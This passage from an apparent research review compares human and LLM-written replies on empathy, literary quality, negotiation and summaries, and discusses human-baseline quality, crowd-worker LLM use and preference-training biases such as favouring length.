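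The formula assumes that both sets of ratings are bell-shaped, equally spread out and independent. Ratings on a five-point scale are only roughly bell-shaped, since they bunch up at the top and often tie. They are also not independent when the same person rates both replies to a prompt. If the two ratings have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of their difference is √(2(1 − *r*)). With *r* = 0.5, the same *g* of 0.54 gives a win rate of 71%.

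A more serious problem is that evaluators may not choose the reply they find more empathetic. The medical studies, some of which recorded both ratings and choices, show how much this can matter.

### Replies to patients

In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other health workers, using real patients' questions or messages. In 13 of the studies, evaluators rated at least one chatbot as significantly more empathic than the professionals. The reviewers could pool a different set of 13, including one that favored the professionals, and the average difference was 0.87 standard deviations in the chatbots' favor (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). The formula converts this to a win rate of 73%, with a range from 65% to 80%.

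The individual results ranged from −0.99 for dermatology questions to 2.08 for patients' complaints. Howcroft and colleagues estimated that 97% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than sampling error (I² = 97%), so the average is a poor guide to any one setting.

For the nine GPT-4 studies, it is possible to calculate how poor. Their average was 1.03, with a standard error of about 0.16. The variance of the true effects between studies was 0.19. A 95% range for the result of a new study is then

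1.03 ± 2.36 × √(0.19 + 0.16²)

where 2.36 is the multiplier for nine studies. This runs from about −0.1 to 2.1, or from a win rate just under 50% to one of 93%. So GPT-4 almost certainly had an advantage on average, but a clinic that repeated the comparison with its own staff could find anything from no difference to a near-total preference for the chatbot.

Some of the variation comes from the questions evaluators answered. Researchers asked about "empathy or bedside manner" in one study, about whether a reply was "empathetic or friendly" in another, and about compassion in a third. Only one of the 15 studies used a validated questionnaire.

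Both exceptions to the general pattern came from dermatology, but there is little reason to think that skin problems explain them. In one, evaluators rated ChatGPT-3.5 below dermatologists. In the other, coders counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in chats with dermatologists and with Med-PaLM 2, a medical LLM, but nobody rated the replies. The dermatologists made more of these statements overall, although the LLM expressed compassion more often and the researchers had not instructed it to be empathic.

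Richter and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* and found an even larger average difference, 1.02 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60, I² = 73%). The formula gives a win rate of 76%, with a range from 62% to 87%.

This is weak confirmation, because at least three of the four studies are also in Howcroft and colleagues' review. It is also unclear which four they are. Richter and colleagues' methods section lists the study by Ayers and colleagues, but their results section replaces it with one by Yan and colleagues, who found almost no difference in empathy between ChatGPT and specialists in bowel disease (3.98 against 3.95 on a five-point scale). With Howcroft and colleagues' effect sizes for the other studies, the set averages about 1.1 with Ayers and about 0.6 with Yan. The published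 1.02 is closer to the first average, so it may not include Yan and colleagues' null result.

### When the more empathetic reply loses

In Ayers and colleagues' data, evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers 1.91 standard deviations higher for empathy than physicians' answers. Under the conversion formula, a gap that large would correspond to evaluators choosing ChatGPT's answer 91% of the time, but they chose it 78.6% of the time. Either the ratings do not fit the formula's assumptions or some evaluators preferred a physician's answer that they found less empathetic.

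When He and colleagues compared answers to Chinese-language questions from autistic patients, ChatGPT scored higher for empathy, but evaluators preferred the physicians' answers overall. ChatGPT's empathy score was 0.80 standard deviations above the physicians', which would imply a win rate of 71%. But when evaluators picked the best of three answers, 46.9% chose the physician's, 34.9% chose ChatGPT's and about 18% chose the answer from ERNIE Bot, a Chinese LLM. Excluding those who chose ERNIE Bot, only 43% chose ChatGPT.

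Richter and colleagues suggest usefulness is the likely reason, since the physicians' answers scored slightly higher on it (3.54 against 3.40). That gap is much smaller than the one in empathy, so it would probably outweigh it only if evaluators of medical advice cared much more about usefulness. Either way, higher empathy ratings can overstate how often people would choose the LLM's reply, and most of the evidence about health care and emotional support consists of such ratings.

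### The New York Times quiz

The best-known comparison outside empathy is a quiz that *The New York Times* published in March 2026. Readers saw five pairs of short passages and chose the one they liked better in each pair, where one was by a published author and the other by an AI. According to SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine*, more than 86,000 people took the quiz and 54% preferred the AI passages. On the scale above, 54% corresponds to a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, about a quarter of the average difference for empathic replies.

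The AI narrowly won against human authors including Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin, but the way the newspaper obtained the passages limits what the result means. According to the quiz's explanation, quoted in *AI or Humans?* (mleddy, 2026), the newspaper had an AI choose an existing piece of strong writing and then write its own version. The AI therefore chose which passages it competed against and could take its subjects from them. The quiz tested whether readers like an AI's reworking of a passage as much as the original, not whether an AI can write a novel that they would like as much as McCarthy's.

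FlowingData, a data visualization site, adds that short, isolated passages do not require sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favor human writers. A novel excerpt also loses the context it was written for, while the AI's passage only had to work by itself.

With 86,000 readers, the standard error is below 0.2 percentage points, but this understates the uncertainty because there were only five pairs of passages. ludditus lists the results for each pair in *I might not be human, after all*. Most readers preferred the passage by Claude Opus 4.5 in four pairs (66%, 54%, 69% and 51%), and 48% preferred it in the fifth. These shares average 57.6%, above the overall 54%, perhaps because the two sources recorded the results at different times.

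Across the five pairs, the standard error of the average is 4.2 points, so 57.6% is 1.8 standard errors above 50%. With so few pairs, luck in the choice of passages would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The quiz is therefore weak evidence about literary writing in general, though it is strong evidence about these five pairs.

Some readers also chose the passage they liked less, although the instructions told them to ignore how it might have been written. In *AI and beauty*, Wageman, an English teacher, describes liking the AI passage in the first pair but clicking on McCarthy's because she was almost certain a person had written it. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read suggests that many readers did something similar but guessed wrong, picking the AI's smoother prose because they thought it was human. If so, the 54% partly measures readers' ideas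 about how AI writes.

### A role-play in which the human lines won

The clearest preference for human writing comes from a simulated negotiation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt used a scenario from a company that makes software for practicing difficult conversations. The learner plays a client who wants a better deal from a software supplier, played by a virtual agent. The company had written the agent's lines for the path a learner follows by making the best choice at every step. For 23 of these lines, the researchers had an LLM write an alternative.

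Half of the 38 participants came from Prolific and half from the researchers' social networks. Each judged about half of the conversation, choosing which of two lines fitted better at each turn and later rating both. At 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half of the participants chose the LLM's line.

About 19 people judged each turn, so the LLM's best result, 68%, represents about 13 people. If everyone had chosen at random, one side or the other would have won a majority at least that large about one time in six. In the LLM's worst result, 5%, one person chose its line.

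That worst result comes at turn 12, after the client says a missing feature will create a lot of work and asks for compensation. The human-written agent replies that the company is already stretched but might provide a free consultant for two weeks. The LLM's agent replies, "You have to see it my way, too. We can't give discounts." The client then thanks the agent for the suggestion, although the LLM's agent has not made one.

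The same thing happened at turn 15, where only 11% chose the LLM's line. In the human-written line, the agent explains that prices have risen 24% but this client will pay only 18% more. In the LLM's line, the agent asks whether the client thinks he works for free. The client then objects that the market "is not in that range", which makes sense only after the human-written line.

The LLM had to fit its lines into a conversation that someone else had built around the human lines. Its instructions included the client's next line, but also required its own lines to be as short as possible and no longer than one sentence. The human lines were often two or three sentences long, which left room for an offer or a reason.

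The LLM was also weak by current standards. Lu and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 90 of the company's scenarios. They chose it because they could not fine-tune stronger proprietary models, which they acknowledge might handle long conversations better. Professional designers, not crowd workers, wrote the human lines. The experiment shows that evaluators do not always prefer LLMs, but any of these circumstances could explain why they preferred the human lines here.

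Lu and colleagues also report that the quality of the LLM's lines degraded as the dialogue went on, but their regression suggests that it barely changed. If the human lines are the baseline, as in the follow-up experiment, their ratings for overall quality rose by 0.027 points per turn on a five-point scale. The LLM's slope was 0.029 points lower, so its ratings fell by only 0.002 points per turn. The two sources were almost level at the start, and by the last turn the gap had grown to about 0.6 points, nearly all of it because the human lines improved. A negotiation builds towards concrete offers, and the script gave most of those to the human-written agent. The participants' choices, unlike their ratings, showed no significant trend over the conversation (p = 0.504).

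### The results on one scale

The table compares the main results. Figures in italics were converted using the formula above, and a negative effect size means that the human text did better.

| Task | Human writers | Source | Effect size | LLM's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients' complaints (empathy) | Patient relations officers | Howcroft and colleagues | 2.08 | *93%* |
| Replies to patients, average (empathy) | Health workers | Howcroft and colleagues | 0.87 | *73%* |
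| Polite feedback | Crowd workers | Zhao and Hawkins | *0.58* | 66% |
| Emotional support, average (empathy) | Laypeople and trained supporters | Ong and colleagues | 0.54 | *65%* |
| Literary passages | Published authors | SmarterX | *0.14* | 54% |
| Answers to autistic patients (preference) | Physicians | Richter and colleagues | *−0.26* | 43% |
| Answers to dermatology patients (empathy) | Dermatologists | Howcroft and colleagues | −0.99 | *24%* |
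| Negotiation role-play | Training designers | Lu and colleagues | – | Below 50% in 20 of 23 turns |

The rows differ in the task, the human writers, the LLM, the evaluators and the question, so the table can't be used to rank tasks. For example, the study of complaints and the study of skin conditions used different models and different kinds of staff, so their results don't show that LLMs are better with complaints than with skin conditions.

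### Conditions that researchers have tested

Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because most other things stay the same. Zhao and Hawkins's evaluators, for example, preferred the LLM's feedback much more when the speaker's goal was to inform than when the speaker had no stated goal.

Wenger and colleagues note that Ovsyannikova and colleagues' evaluators found the AI more compassionate about good experiences as well as bad ones. So the familiar pattern of comforting someone in distress can't be the only reason LLMs do well.

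The results depend on which LLM is used. A study by He and colleagues gave the same questions to ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot. ChatGPT clearly beat the physicians on empathy, while ERNIE Bot scored slightly, but not significantly, below them. Newer models probably do better, but the medical studies do not establish this. In Howcroft and colleagues' review, GPT-4's average advantage was twice GPT-3.5's (1.03 against 0.51), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16) because results varied so much within each group.

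Preferences also depend on who is evaluating. In a study of questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease, rheumatologists rated ChatGPT-4's Chinese answers as significantly more empathic than their colleagues' answers, but patients did not. For English answers, patients strongly favored ChatGPT-4, while rheumatologists saw no clear difference. For literary prose, Wageman summarizes an experiment in which college students and graduate writing students compared AI passages with human imitations of well-known authors. The college students always rated the AI passages higher. The writing students preferred the human passages until researchers fine-tuned the AI on the authors' work.

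In live conversation, people's ratings depend a lot on whether they want to talk to an AI or a human. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the AI's advantage came mainly from people who had asked for an AI. Still, people who had asked for a human and got an AI were more satisfied than those who had asked for an AI and got a human. The researchers could randomize which partner people got but not which one they asked for, so people who ask for an AI may also differ in other ways that affect their ratings.

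This experiment also suggests that LLMs do not lose their advantage simply because a conversation has more than one turn. But in Yan and colleagues' medical study, evaluators rated ChatGPT and the physicians equally across the full set of questions, yet rated ChatGPT as less empathetic and worse overall on excerpts from longer consultations.

### Patterns that nobody has tested directly

Other conditions vary only between studies. Nearly all the comparisons that LLMs win involve a single short message between strangers. APS Observer reports that Ong and colleagues list the studies' short duration and the lack of attention to factors such as culture and loneliness among the field's main limitations.

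The medical studies provide weak evidence that chatbots have less of an advantage over health workers who know the patient. Health workers answered their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. In one, GPT-4's advantage was 0.48, less than half its average. In the other, the dermatology study, evaluators rated ChatGPT-3.5 far below the doctors. A doctor who knows the patient can mention last month's test or a worry from the previous visit, even if neither is in the message, which is all the chatbot sees.

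The role-play fits the same pattern, since the designers knew what the supplier could offer and the LLM had to guess. In Zhao and Hawkins's experiment, neither the people nor the LLMs had read the poem, so the human writers had no private knowledge. Perhaps LLMs tend to win when everything relevant is in the prompt, and people do better when they know something the LLM does not. But this explanation rests on a handful of studies that also differ in their models, their evaluators and the skill of their human writers.

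## How good are the human replies in these comparisons?

The human replies come from many kinds of writers, from crowd workers inventing a line for a fictional character to doctors answering their own patients. If most of these writers are strangers with little reason to try hard, the results might only mean that people prefer an LLM to an unmotivated stranger. Weak human replies probably explain part of the LLMs' advantage, but LLMs have also beaten selected and trained writers.

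### Why people write the replies

Many crowd workers take care over their replies, but a thoughtful reply usually earns the same fee as a dull one. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. A worker who finished in three minutes would earn $25 an hour. Researchers also rarely refuse to pay. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 712,930 submissions to Prolific and found approval rates above 99%.

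The crowd workers who wrote the replies in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment also had no relationship to protect. A real friend of Jenny, the poet in one of the scenarios, would know how she takes criticism and would have to face her the next day.

Researchers can improve the human replies by selecting the writers, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues did. If compassion follows a bell curve and their panel ranked the writers perfectly, the five they kept out of ten would average about 0.74 standard deviations above the typical writer. Selecting for skill doesn't give the writers more knowledge of the person they are answering.

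Reddit commenters are unpaid, but they choose which posts to answer. Someone who replies to a post about panic attacks may have had them, and knows that the poster will probably read the reply. Commenters can also write carelessly or unkindly, since nobody has hired them to help.

Professionals have the most training but often little time, and they may know no more about the recipient than a crowd worker does. The physicians in Ayers and colleagues' study, for example, were answering strangers on a public forum.

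Which human replies researchers should compare with an LLM's depends on the question. If someone's realistic alternative to a chatbot is a Reddit thread, ordinary Reddit comments are a fair comparison, however careless they are. But if the question is whether people can write as well as LLMs, the human writers need the time, information and motivation to do their best.

### Replies taken from live conversations

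A capable writer can look weak if evaluators judge a reply outside the setting it was written for. In *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ESConv, a collection of crowd-sourced conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. They randomly selected 25 dialogue histories and compared the human supporter's next reply with replies from the LLMs GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and from three smaller models they had trained on ESConv.

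Six raters with a background in psychology scored the replies on seven-point scales. The averages for the human supporters and the two LLMs were:

| Quality | Human | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5.24 | 5.78 | 6.08 |
| Identifying the person's needs | 4.76 | 5.54 | 6.06 |
| Comforting | 4.38 | 5.44 | 5.70 |
| Suggestions | 4.00 | 4.78 | 5.30 |
| Overall | 4.42 | 5.28 | 5.60 |

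DeepSeek-R1 scored significantly higher than the human supporters on every quality. GPT-4o did too, except on fluency and suggestions, where its lead could be due to chance. None of the three smaller models scored significantly higher than the human supporters on any quality. The sample was small. Every published average is a multiple of 0.02, so each source probably received only 50 ratings, or two per reply.

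The raters said they gave higher scores to replies that seemed long and comprehensive. The two LLMs averaged about 50 words per reply. They wrote more than the human supporters and combined more strategies. In ESConv as a whole, human supporters used a single strategy in 82% of their replies.

A short reply with one strategy can make sense in a live conversation, because the supporter can continue in the next turn. In one example, a person on disability benefits says that a machine at work trapped their hand. The human supporter expresses shock and says sorry. GPT-4o also expresses sympathy, then asks how the person is coping with the pain and the changes in daily life. The human supporter could have asked that a moment later, but the raters saw only one reply. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future studies assess whole conversations.

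### Ordinary support on Reddit

Alghamdi, Kumarage and colleagues (2025), in *REDDITESS*, studied the support people give each other on Reddit forums about anxiety, depression, stress, post-traumatic stress disorder and general mental health. They collected 8,503 comments, along with the original posters' replies to them. They judged each comment's effectiveness by three signs: whether the poster later acknowledged the support in general, how other users voted on the comment, and whether the poster's reply to it was grateful and positive. 67% of the comments were effective by a majority of these signs.

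Effective comments most often validated the poster's feelings, expressed empathy, described similar experiences, affirmed the poster or gave advice. Some effective comments were as short as the single word "hugs", which could mean a lot to a poster. Other comments were harsh, self-centred or dismissive. Some commenters joined in the poster's complaints, which could count as effective support if the poster wanted that.

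Alghamdi and colleagues then asked three annotators to compare human comments with LLM replies to 141 of the posts, without telling them which were which. The annotators preferred the human comments for 49 posts and the LLM replies for 21, rated the two as equal for 34, and could not agree on the other 37. Among the 70 posts with a clear preference, they chose the human comments 70% of the time, more than three standard errors above chance.

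This result conflicts with other comparisons in which evaluators preferred LLMs to Reddit commenters. One likely reason is that Alghamdi and colleagues used weaker LLMs: GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. The annotators found some of the LLMs' replies overdramatic or repetitive. Llama 2 also generated false claims of personal experience, such as being a first responder.

The selection of comments probably helped the human side too. The researchers had gathered 59,666 comments, but for this comparison they drew only on those that the original poster had answered, about one in seven. Posters sometimes reply to argue, but they are presumably more likely to answer a comment that engages with their problem, so a random comment from the same forums might have done worse. Two studies that use "Reddit comments" as their baseline can therefore set LLMs very different standards.

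### Stronger human writers

Research on news summaries had already shown how much the human baseline matters. For years, researchers tested summarisation systems on two large datasets whose human reference summaries were taken from news websites. One used the bullet points that accompanied CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the other used the bold opening text of BBC articles. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* that raters judged these summaries worse than the output of most automatic systems.

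Zhang and colleagues then hired six experienced writers through Upwork, a website for freelancers. They chose the best applicants after a trial of five articles each, and paid them $4 for every summary, which took about 12 to 15 minutes. Raters compared their work with summaries by Instruct Davinci, an early OpenAI model that could follow instructions. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that raters judged faithful to the article, and the other scores are on five-point scales:

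| Source of summary | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model scored 0.67 points higher than the original references on coherence and 0.95 higher on relevance. It scored 0.13 lower than the freelancers on coherence and only 0.14 higher on relevance, so most of its apparent advantage over people had come from the poor quality of the original references.

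In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, evaluators preferred the freelancers and the model equally often overall. Both sources averaged just over 50 words. Individual evaluators had different preferences, though, and their agreement was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One freelancer who also served as an evaluator preferred the model 57% of the time, even though the model copied far more text from the articles than this writer did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may not always write in the style they prefer to read, but with 100 pairs, 57% could easily be luck.

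The tie between LLMs and good hired writers may not have lasted as the models improved. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites another comparison in which evaluators preferred LLM summaries to freelancers' up to 84% of the time, though that is the highest figure rather than an average.

LLMs have kept their advantage in empathic writing over the crisis responders in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study and, in most of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, over health workers. Weak human writers therefore cannot fully explain the LLMs' success.

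These results still don't show that LLMs outdo people at their best. A crisis responder who answers a written prompt cannot ask clarifying questions, and a doctor with a full waiting room may value a correct answer over a warm one. The studies are more convincing in ruling out lack of skill as the reason human replies were rated lower than in ruling out lack of time, information or motivation.

### Human replies that an LLM helped to write

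Some supposedly human replies may be written partly or entirely by AI. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who use LLMs to help with their answers and automated agents that complete surveys themselves. Both can contaminate a human baseline, but they differ in how common they are and how they affect results.

The first estimates of LLM use by crowd workers were high. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older crowd-work website, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries involved an LLM. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave 168 Prolific workers a similar task that July. They estimated LLM use at about a third, using a classifier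 trained on summaries people wrote before LLMs were widespread and on summaries from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Summarising a dense abstract is tedious for a person and easy for an LLM, so the task made using a chatbot tempting. Later studies of more typical surveys on Prolific found much lower rates. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke data from 928 participants, recorded between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. Xu and Malkin surveyed people about drones that summer and found LLM use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on MTurk.

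Some higher figures come from cruder measures. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. People copy and paste for many reasons, so this is at most an upper limit on LLM use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, found that 44 of the 100 respondents who had crowd-sourced free text reported seeing LLM use in it. The most common signs were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast answers, neither of which proves LLM use.

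The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who matched Prolific records with the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Although 68% of them had used it for a study at some point, ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of their submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those affected submissions. The researchers found no increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

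The 1% and 9% figures may be compatible, because Sehgal and colleagues counted every kind of study, including those in which participants only click on answers. About 58% of the affected submissions involved free text. If, for example, one submission in ten asked for free text, the rate among those would be about 6%. The researchers also couldn't see use of other chatbots, though sampling regular ChatGPT users may have raised their estimate. They found that LLM use was more likely in longer and better-paid studies, so paying people to write at length could attract more of it.

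### Automated respondents

Fully automated respondents became a prominent worry in late 2025, when the political scientist Sean Westwood described one he had built and tested. He called the threat to online surveys "potentially existential" in an abstract that the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reprints. His test showed that such respondents can work, but it didn't measure how many are already taking surveys.

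Estimates of how many respondents are automated vary widely. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk as automated, but no more than 1% on any other platform. Most of these resembled older scripted bots, which give poor answers, rather than LLMs. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check its detection tool.

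*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by a different group, used its own tests on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers tested in person. The rate varied greatly by platform in both studies, but they used different tests and platforms, so the true rate remains uncertain.

### How contamination changes a win rate

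If people submit LLM replies as their own, the LLM's measured advantage will usually be too small. Suppose that an LLM wrote a share *c* of the "human" replies, and that evaluators choose at random between two LLM replies. If *w* is the LLM's win rate against replies that people really wrote, the measured win rate *W* is

W = (1 − c)w + 0.5c

Solving for *w* gives (*W* − 0.5*c*)/(1 − *c*). For Zhao and Hawkins's 66%, the true win rate would be 66.2% with 1% contamination and 67.6% with 9%. If LLMs wrote a third of the human replies, as in the early estimates for summaries, it would be 74%. This kind of contamination therefore cannot explain why evaluators preferred the LLM, because it could only make the measured preference smaller.

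Evidence supports the assumption that LLM help improves the human replies. In Veselovsky and colleagues' data, summaries suspected of being LLM-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, while the others kept 31%. In the keystroke study, participants who seemed to outsource their answers outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

Scripted bots have the opposite effect because they make the human replies look worse. If 1% of the human replies were nonsense that always lost, a measured AI win rate of 66% would correspond to 65.7% against real people. At 16%, the highest rate Gordon and colleagues found on MTurk, it would be about 60%. Zhao and Hawkins recruited through Prolific, where 1% is more plausible, and a researcher who reads the replies would probably notice nonsense anyway.

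Attempts to prevent contamination can also weaken the human baseline. When Veselovsky and colleagues directly asked workers not to use LLMs, even the summaries that appeared to be human-written kept fewer keywords. Removing suspected LLM replies afterwards carries a similar risk. Xu and Malkin found that suspected LLM answers were longer and more detailed, so a researcher who discards replies for being too polished may also discard some of the best human writing and exaggerate the LLMs' advantage.

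Evaluators can use chatbots too. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 53% of the affected submissions involved fixed formats such as choices and ratings. If an evaluator asks a chatbot which reply is better and submits its answer, that answer is counted as a human preference. Prolific's LLM detector would not catch this because it checks only open-ended answers.

### What to report about the human writers

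*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemistry and biology, covers much of what readers need to know about a human baseline. Under the standard, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. They should also describe the test conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why.

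Developers do not yet report all of this consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they included many of the details only some of the time and a few not at all.

The same requirements would make comparisons of replies easier to interpret. In Bai and colleagues' study, for example, the human supporters were writing one turn of a live chat, while the LLMs received a list of support strategies, two examples and a reminder that a single reply could combine several strategies. The raters favored comprehensive replies, so the difference in instructions may explain some of the LLMs' lead.

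## Do training, length and familiar style explain the preference?

Preference training adjusts a model to write the kind of reply that people chose in earlier comparisons, which gives LLMs an advantage over human writers. This training explains how LLMs came to write replies that evaluators like, but not which qualities of the replies they like. Researchers have measured two possibilities, length and familiar wording. In the clearest test, length accounted for about a quarter of a model's lead over human writers.

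### How preference training works

An LLM first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it to imitate examples of good replies. Preference training usually comes next. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied an early version to summaries of Reddit posts.

In the first step, paid labelers read a post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these choices.

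Next, they used the choices to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a score *r* for each summary instead of text. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one summary beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Conversely, the 66% win rate in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment on polite feedback corresponds to a lead of 0.66 points.

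Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the summary that the labeler chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored that summary one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below.

Finally, Stiennon and colleagues adjusted the LLM itself. It wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring summaries more likely. An LLM can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes by writing strange text that happens to score well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original LLM:

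R = r − β ln(π_new / π_old)

Here π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the adjusted and original LLMs would write that summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.05, the value they used for their largest model, a summary loses 0.05 × ln 100 = 0.23 points if the adjusted LLM is 100 times as likely as the original to write it.

### Practice for the test

A blind comparison between a human reply and an LLM's reply closely resembles the comparisons used in preference training. Training has in effect adjusted the LLM for this test through thousands of similar comparisons, while Zhao and Hawkins's human writers finished their replies before any evaluator saw them.

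Stiennon and colleagues' results show how much preference training can matter. The human summaries came from Reddit users who had summarized their own posts. A model trained only to imitate such summaries won 43% of comparisons against them, while a model one-tenth its size won 61% after preference training. The largest preference-trained model won about 70%, and labelers gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7, compared with 23% of the human ones.

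*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in longer answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to search the web and answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by hired contractors and trained a separate reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, without further training of the LLM. Evaluators preferred its answers to the contractors' 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These win rates are not adjusted for length.

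Choosing each answer from 64 was probably essential to the model's 56% win rate against the contractors' answers. Evaluators preferred the chosen answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time, a lead of 0.75 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. The chosen answers led the contractors' by only 0.24 points. If these leads can be subtracted, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, single answers would have trailed the contractors' by 0.51 points and won only about 37% of the time. A person who could write 64 drafts and have an expert on the evaluators' tastes pick one would have a similar advantage.

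The contractors also had some preparation, since they used the same browser as the model and their instructions emphasized much the same criteria as the evaluators'. The Reddit users did not know these criteria, and Nakano and colleagues note that many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers. The model had a much smaller lead over the contractors than over the Reddit users.

But the two win rates aren't strictly comparable. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed the model's citations, hired new evaluators and gave them minimal instructions. This makes the 69% more relevant to ordinary readers, but the model's style still differed from that of Reddit answers, so the evaluators may have been able to tell them apart.

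Outsiders can't check how closely a commercial chatbot's training resembles a particular experiment. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies probably collect a lot of preference data but rarely release it. The resemblance may not need to be close, because preference training can carry over to new tasks. Stiennon and colleagues trained their largest model only on Reddit posts, but its summaries of news articles scored 5.25 out of 7, against 5.54 for human summaries that were almost twice as long.

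Preference training is compatible with the other explanations of why evaluators choose LLM replies, because it can teach an LLM to produce whatever labelers reward, such as longer replies or signs of care. Identifying what the LLM learned requires evidence about particular features of its replies.

### Length and formatting

Longer replies often win, but they also tend to contain more information, so this doesn't show that people like length for its own sake. To separate length from information, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, created pairs of replies meant to differ in only one feature.

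The researchers took a reply to a question and had GPT-4o rewrite it to exaggerate one feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. They did this for 100 questions per feature, collected three human judgments on each pair, and scored the pairs with four reward models.

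People chose the longer version in only 33.7% of the 89 pairs that had a majority preference, while reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. The standard error on the human figure is about 5 points, so it is clear evidence that people disliked the padding. The gap was similar for technical jargon, which people chose 20.9% of the time and reward models 47.5%. But when GPT-4o added structure to a reply, such as a list, reward models preferred it 89.5% of the time and people about as often.

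Features that people dislike in isolation can still be common in the replies they choose. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two replies contained jargon, that reply was chosen 54.4% of the time. Experts use technical terms, so jargon in ordinary replies may come with better information. When GPT-4o added jargon but no information, people did not prefer the reply with jargon. The reward models, which were trained on ordinary replies, scored it much more favorably than people did.

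When the researchers retrained the reward models on pairs in which the padded, jargon-filled or vague reply lost, the models' preference for longer replies fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure. This supports the idea that the reward models had learned these preferences from their training data. It may not take much data, since *From Lists to Emojis* found that a reward model developed a significant bias towards a format when biased data made up less than 1% of its training data.

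Stiennon and colleagues' data suggest a similar difference between people and reward models. The researchers had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people to compare each edited summary with the original. These evaluators preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when it was longer and 76.2% of the time when it was shorter. The larger reward model preferred longer edited versions about as often as people did (89.2%), but preferred shorter ones less often (66.0%).

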